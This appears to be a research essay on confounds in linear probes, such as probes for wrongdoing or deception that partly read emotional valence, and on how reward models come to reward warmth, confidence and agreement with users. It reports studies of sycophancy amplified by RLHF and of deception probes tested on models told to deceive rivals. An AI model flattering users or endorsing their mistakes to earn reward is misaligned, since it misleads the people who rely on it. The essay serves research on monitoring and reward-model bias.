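Matched controls keep the format and most of the words constant and change only the target. They guard against probes that learn the style of a dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with at least 98% accuracy. They then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless but kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests as harmful.

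When Wang and colleagues reworded the harmless requests so that they no longer resembled the originals, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. They had also learned alarming words, since they flagged 40–80% of harmless requests like "How to kill a Python process". Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

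A control that swaps a bomb for bread removes both the harm and the unpleasantness, so it can't show which of the two a probe measures. A better control keeps the valence the same, such as a pair of equally cheerful sales pitches, one for a real fund and one for a fake fund.

A probe can pass such a test and still read valence. Within a pair that matches in valence, the $t + 2v$ probe scores the wrongful text 1 higher than the innocent one, which is the correct difference. It fails only when it compares a pleasant wrong with an unpleasant duty, or applies one cut-off to both.

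### Held-out data with reversed valence

The best way to expose a probe that reads valence instead of its target is to test it on data where the two are negatively correlated. The developer has to fix the probe, the cut-off and the direction of the scale before the test. In studies of unsupervised methods, researchers often choose the better-scoring direction after seeing the labels, which would turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9 and hide this failure.

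Retraining the probe for each test can mislead in the other direction. Jayabahu tested two probes on a Llama model under the same system prompt. The first had been trained with that prompt and the second with a different one. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with an ally, but on conversations with a rival, the first probe's AUC for the truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. A change in a retrained probe's score may therefore come from the probe rather than the model's activations.

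Reversed data can only reveal confounds that somebody has thought of. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues studied on Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect on all three of their confound tests, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs. The researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain.

### Projecting valence out

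A developer could instead remove valence from the activations and train the probe on what is left. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can't recover a category if and only if all its classes have the same average vector. In the toy example, removing $v$ turns $t + 2v$ into $t$, which solves the problem.

The solution requires a separate estimate of $v$. If the developer estimates it from the original training texts, the unpleasant group is the same as the cruel group, so the supposed valence direction is $t + 2v$. Removing this direction gives the cruel and kind groups the same average, so no linear probe can separate them.

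There may also be no single valence direction to remove. Khan and colleagues built one direction from emotional texts and another from tweets. In the smaller model, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.72 after the dominant component was removed, so removing one would leave 69% of the other's length. Radwan and colleagues found that after a valence axis is removed, a retrained classifier can recover sentiment almost as well as before.

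The opposite risk is removing too much, because some targets are partly evaluative. Wrongdoing is a kind of badness, so a good wrongdoing direction might be $0.6t + 0.8v$, where $t$ now stands for whatever is specific to wrongdoing. Suppose wrongful and innocent texts differ by 3 along this direction, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. The best probe then has an AUC of 0.98. Projecting out $v$ discards real evidence of wrongdoing, which reduces the difference to 1.8 and the AUC to 0.90. The loss could be larger in practice. In Liga and colleagues' 14 models, the moral direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72–0.94 with a direction for other norms, so projecting out the other-norms direction would leave only 12–48% of the moral direction's squared length.

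A more careful projection can't fully avoid this. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one, even if they rearrange the remaining directions differently.

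The choice of projection matters when the rest of the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues wanted Llama models to stop using stereotypes when choosing between "he" and "she" (for a plumber, say) but to keep using factual gender (for a waitress). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. One standard projection reduced this factor to 3.5 and another to 7.7, while their own method, which preserves the link between the activations and the target, reduced it only to 13.4. All three reduced stereotyping about equally. But their method requires the unwanted direction and the target direction to be distinct, and it sometimes fails in middle layers, where probes often work best.

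### Causal tests

Steering can show whether a direction affects a model's behavior, but the researcher has to measure the confound as well as the target. If a probe for wrongdoing finds the direction $t + 2v$, where $t$ is the wrongdoing direction and $v$ is the valence direction, steering along it moves an activation twice as far in valence as in wrongdoing. A change in the model's moral verdicts therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe found wrongdoing.

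In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model along emotion directions taken from probes. On a ten-point scale of emotional tone, three raters gave the text an average of 7.29 after positive steering and 1.08 after negative steering. The directions clearly affect tone, but about 40% of the recognisable tokens in the anger-steered text were expletives, so the anger direction might be partly a direction for swearing.

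A probe can also measure a property accurately without being a good way to change it. When Jayabahu told Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, steering with the probe trained on both kinds of conversation moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, for trials where the true bit was 1. Steering with the probe that had failed as a truth detector moved it between 16% and 93%. How strongly a probe steers a model therefore doesn't prove whether the probe measures the right thing.

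### A test plan for a wrongdoing probe

Suppose a company wants to scan messages for wrongdoing without flagging everything unpleasant. The developer could start by writing 200 scenarios in four versions each:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The landlord sent his tenants out into the freezing rain at 3 a.m. because the rent was a day late. | The landlord threw his tenants a rooftop party with a live band, using the deposits he was holding for them. |
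| Innocent | The landlord sent his tenants out into the freezing rain at 3 a.m. because he could smell gas. | The landlord threw his tenants a rooftop party with a live band, using his own savings. |

Within each column only the last few words change, and none of them is an obvious trigger word such as "stole". One group of people rates how wrong the landlord's conduct is, and another rates how unpleasant the events are. The developer drops or rewrites scenarios until the correlation between the two ratings is close to zero. At $r = 0.1$, the toy probe would keep a difference of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ in the right direction.

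The developer trains on 140 scenarios and tests on the other 60, keeping all four versions of a scenario together so that the probe can't benefit from having seen the same landlord. Three comparisons then show what the probe measures. These are the AUCs that the toy model predicts if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction:

| Probe | Unpleasant wrong against pleasant innocent | Wrong against innocent, equally pleasant | Pleasant wrong against unpleasant innocent |
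|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing only ($t$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed ($t + 2v$) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Unpleasantness only ($v$) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An ordinary test set contains the first comparison, which can't be used to distinguish the probes. The decision should be based on the third. A classifier that only counts words should be run on the same tests, because a probe that does no better than that classifier has probably learned vocabulary.

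The developer next tests the probe on real messages not written for the experiment, including friendly scam emails and innocent but unpleasant messages such as accident reports, redundancy notices and hospital letters. The developer fixes the cut-off before measuring false alarms on the innocent messages. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 involve wrongdoing and 1,000 are innocent but unpleasant. If the probe flags 5% of those 1,000, it raises 50 false alarms and catches at most 10 real cases.

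If the probe fails, projection can help show why. The developer estimates a valence direction from scenes with no moral content, such as a hot bath and a burst pipe, then removes that direction and retrains the probe. If the third comparison improves and the second stays the same, valence was the problem. If the second gets worse, the projection has also removed some evidence of wrongdoing, and better training data would be a safer solution.

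The developer can also steer the model along the probe's direction and ask it how wrong the conduct in each scenario was and how unpleasant the events were. If steering changes the answers about unpleasantness more than the answers about wrongness, the direction probably still contains valence. The developer should also rerun the tests with a prompt that gives the model an evil character, since such a prompt reversed the scores that Gilg and colleagues' preference probe gave to harmful tasks in Gemma. The developer can add any failures to the training set, but then needs a new test set, because the old one no longer shows how the probe handles confounds it wasn't trained on.

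## How reward models turn tone into reward

Reward models learn from tens or hundreds of thousands of human choices between responses. If the better responses also tend to be warmer, the model can learn to give warmer responses higher scores. A developer who trains a wrongdoing probe on a few hundred scenarios can rewrite them until tone and wrongdoing are no longer correlated, but a reward model's training data is far too large to rewrite by hand.

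### From an activation to a score

To build a reward model, a developer usually starts with a trained language model and replaces the part that predicts the next token with a reward head, which turns an activation into a single number. The model processes a prompt and a response, and the head takes the final-layer activation $h$ at the last token. In the simplest design, the score is

$$r = w \cdot h$$

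where $w$ is a vector of learned weights. Apart from the length of $w$, this is a projection onto a direction. A reward head of this kind is therefore a linear probe for human preference.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

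$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by 1 point and a 95% chance if it leads by 3. Training adjusts $w$, and usually the rest of the model too, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 4 from another.

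If $w$ starts at zero and the activations stay fixed, the first training step moves it along the average activation of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones, which is again the difference of means. The head therefore at first rewards everything that differs on average between the two groups, including tone, and later steps can correct this only as far as the data allow.

### How warmth acquires weight when no rater cares about it

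Suppose every training pair has one right answer and one wrong one, and one of the two is warm and the other cold. The raters ignore tone and always choose the right answer, which is the warm one in 80% of pairs. The reward model detects warmth perfectly, but its evidence about correctness favors the right answer in only 80% of pairs, whether that answer is warm or cold.

The weights that fit these choices best are the log-odds of each clue:

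$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

The reward model therefore adds 1.39 points for warmth, the same as for apparent correctness. When the evidence about correctness is accurate, a cold right answer and a warm wrong one tie, because each gets one of these bonuses. When the evidence is misleading, the warm wrong answer gets both and scores 2.77 points higher. On average it scores 0.55 points higher, although no rater chose a wrong answer.

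A model that judged correctness with 90% accuracy would give correctness 2.20 points, and the cold right answer would lead by 0.37 on average. Balancing the data would also help, because if the right answer were warm in half of the pairs, warmth would add $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ points.

Developers then use the scores to train a chat model, which can make a modest bonus much more visible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, which in its ideal form reweights the original model's responses:

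$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If warm and cold responses were equally common and otherwise equally good, a bonus of 1.39 points for warmth would make 80% of responses warm at $\beta = 1$ and 94% at $\beta = 2$.

### How much agreement the preference data reward

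Real preference data contain a similar correlation for agreement, though a weaker one than in the example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets validated what the user had said. The last column below adds the log-odds a reward model would assign to agreement if it could detect no other difference between responses.

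| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less | Log-odds, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Much of this preference for agreement is appropriate, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, raters favored the response that agreed more with the user, by a margin of 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the response that agreed less.

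Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people just like flattery. But they point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. In the example, the model learns to associate warm answers with reward in the same way.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

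In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues looked for such associations in ten open reward models. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma 2.

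A small Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and some of its lowest to words for murder and rape. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Many of its lowest scores went to fragments of code, which are useless as answers but not unpleasant.

The researchers then compared the scores with two expert-made lists of positive and negative words. On both lists, positive words earned higher rewards than negative ones. In 8 of the 10 models, reward also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

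The question asks for something good, so a careful human grader would also score "love" above "mould". As Christian and colleagues point out, a high score for "love" is therefore not in itself a bias. The steeper slope among positive words may not be a bias either. "Headache" and "genocide" are both plainly wrong answers, so a grader has little reason to score them differently, while "nice" and "love" are plausible answers of different quality.

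Changing the question to "the worst thing ever" gave negative words the higher rewards, so the models were not simply scoring pleasantness regardless of the question. The slope was also steeper among negative words on average, but only 5 of the 10 models showed this. Christian and colleagues compare the change to a framing effect in people, who attend more to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one.

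Comparing scores on the two questions could also show whether a word earns a bonus regardless of what the user asked. Suppose "love" scores 4 points above the average word when the question asks for the greatest thing and 3 points below it when the question asks for the worst. By the arithmetic used earlier for reversed questions, 3.5 of the 4 points come from how well the word fits the question and 0.5 from the word itself. Christian and colleagues don't report this split, but some of their results suggest that the word's own contribution isn't always zero.

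One such result comes from a search for the short answers that the small Gemma-based model scores highest. The top answer to "the greatest thing" scored 9.4, while the top answer to "the worst thing" scored only 4.6. When the researchers allowed longer answers, those that scored well for "the worst thing" often called the question subjective instead of naming anything bad. The researchers suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it is appropriate.

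The low scores for names of minority groups are more worrying. "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, so a poor fit with one question can't explain it. Christian and colleagues suspect that such names occur disproportionately in unsafe responses that raters rejected, which would have taught the models to penalise the names along with the hostile text around them.

Comparing the reward models' rankings with people's gives another hint that the models favour emotionally warm answers. On a website where 12,515 users chose between pairs of things, people, and concepts, "Universe" ranked first. It ranked about 320th in the models' average ranking, and five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. However, the website's question, "Which do you rank higher?", was slightly different from the one given to the models, and its users aren't a representative sample.

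### What a reward model inherits from its base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared words for communion, such as "love" and "family", with words for agency, such as "freedom" and "success". They used 54 versions of the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions on ten leading reward models.

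When the question was positive, Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked agency words higher. The top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. When the question was negative, both differences reversed. The word probabilities of small Gemma and Llama models showed the same contrast before any preference training.

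Differences in moral vocabulary did not reverse as neatly. Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for loyalty and sanctity lower, whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. These differences can't simply mean that one family values authority more, because that should lower the ranking of authority words when the question asks for the worst thing.

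The researchers trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to test whether preference data can erase what a model inherits. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it closed. In further runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the gap. A model based on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

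Two reward models from another developer still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may also have preserved that model's preferences.

Preference data therefore correct the model's rankings slowly and incompletely, and only where the pairs test them. If few users compare a response that praises freedom with one that praises love, the labels will do little to change how the model ranks the two.

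"Love" and "freedom" are both positive words, so this study is about which good things a model favours, not whether it favours good over bad. But a reward model starts with its base model's directions, so it could inherit valence in the same way. Berg and Kaiser found that preference training made OLMo act more on its existing valence direction, but this is only an analogy because that training used no separate reward model.

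### Tone, praise and agreement at fixed correctness

To test whether a warm tone earns reward when the content stays the same, researchers need pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones, rather than single words.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and language models used as judges prefer flattering answers more than people do. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them more flattering and agreeable. Four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or somewhat less often. General-purpose language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

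The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs, which the average doesn't show. They often rewarded flattery where people didn't, or penalised it where people liked it. Still, the average is evidence against the idea that reward models always exaggerate people's taste for praise.

Positive tone in general is harder to isolate, because rewriting a text changes more than its tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that a language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text also fixed its typos. They had the model rewrite each text twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back, and compared the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. The estimated effect of sentiment on reward was larger than in a plain comparison of positive and negative texts.

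This method can't remove changes that come with only one sentiment, including changes of fact. Here are four of the published sample rewrites, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM:

| Positive and negative versions | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A degree prepares you, or is unable to | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| A soup is a "wonderful" or a "disappointing" example of its kind | 0.102 | 0.051 |
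| It is "great" or "frustrating" to try relaxation techniques | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| One cigarette is like "enjoying" or "suffering from" one a day | 0.049 | 0.052 |

The largest drop comes from the rewrite that also reverses a factual claim. The soup example loses half its score even though its rewrite reverses no factual claim, and the last two rows barely change. Four examples can't establish an average, but they show why an apparent effect of sentiment may partly be an effect of correctness.

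A confident tone has a clearer effect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer carried this phrase, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five preferred the one without it. The content was fixed, but confidence isn't the same as warmth, since a confident answer can be cold.

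*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a smaller sign of enthusiasm, the exclamation mark, as in "Sure!", among the surface features that reward models can favour.

Tests of whether reward models favour agreement with the user usually compare responses that also differ in correctness, so they measure how often agreement outweighs correctness. Fein and colleagues took questions for which each reward model had ranked the answers correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Shapira and colleagues used prompts that contained a user's mistake and compared 64 responses that endorsed it with 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements received a higher average reward.

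That average also predicted the results when the researchers generated several responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected response more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where endorsements received higher rewards, and less likely on the others.

None of these studies measures the reward for warmth while holding correctness fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic, but that work concerns chat models' behaviour, not reward models' scores.

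### Attempts to separate the kinds of value

One approach is to remove an unwanted direction from the final activation before the head computes the score. If $p$ is a direction of length 1, the new score is

$$r' = w\cdot\bigl(h-(h\cdot p)\,p\bigr) = \bigl(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\bigr)\cdot h$$

With a linear head, removing $p$ from the activation is therefore the same as removing it from the weights. Fein and colleagues built such directions from differences of means, such as the difference between hedged and direct versions of the same answer. Removing the hedging direction reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. Removing a length direction lowered that accuracy only to 69.3%.

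Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. We would expect this if the reward models represent both kinds of agreement mostly along one direction. Praise might be easier to remove, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that chat models represent it separately from agreement.

Another approach is to change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected responses, added one unwanted feature, such as vagueness or flattery, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. This reduced the models' disagreement with people on vagueness by 22.8 percentage points. On flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the new data made them choose those answers even less.

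Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such endorsements more common. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement. They have not tested it in a full training run.

Multi-attribute reward models score several kinds of quality separately. HelpSteer, a dataset that developers use for this, contains human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM predicts several such ratings and combines them into one score.

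Rating attributes separately doesn't guarantee that the ratings measure separate qualities. If a pleasant tone makes raters more generous about both helpfulness and correctness, as the halo effect would predict, every rating will partly reflect tone. HelpSteer's five attributes don't include warmth, so a developer can't simply reduce it directly. Combining the attributes also brings back a single scale. In the soup example, ArmoRM's combined score halved when "wonderful" became "disappointing".

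Naming a value explicitly in the grading criteria can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade responses by criteria such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small Llama model on the grades. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. But the result shows that a separate score for empathy can still reward agreement if the grader counts agreement as empathy.

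### Whether the reward head reads a general valence direction

No study discussed here has shown that a reward head reads a general valence direction. Christian and colleagues measured scores for words without examining activations. Fein and colleagues examined the final activations, but only for specific features such as length and hedging. A general preference for positive content would explain the results, but narrower preferences for confidence, agreement and enthusiasm would explain them equally well.

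A direct test would be fairly simple, because a linear head is a single vector $w$. Researchers could estimate a valence direction $v$ of length 1 in the reward model's final layer, using texts that differ in pleasantness but not in accuracy or helpfulness. The inner product $w \cdot v$ is then the number of points each unit of valence adds to the reward. If $w$ had a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with $v$, each unit would add 0.6 points. A warm answer 4 units further along $v$ than a cold one would gain 2.4 points from valence. If nothing else differed, the predicted probability of preferring the warm answer would be 92%.

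The researchers would also need to check that this matters for real responses. They could write a right and a wrong version of each answer, each in a warm and a cold tone, and score all four before and after removing $v$. If the reward head responds to general valence, removing $v$ should shrink the bonus for warmth in medical advice, film reviews and apologies, and shrink it much more than removing random directions does. The gap between right and wrong answers should stay largely intact. If the bonus shrank only in film reviews, $v$ would represent praise for films rather than general valence.
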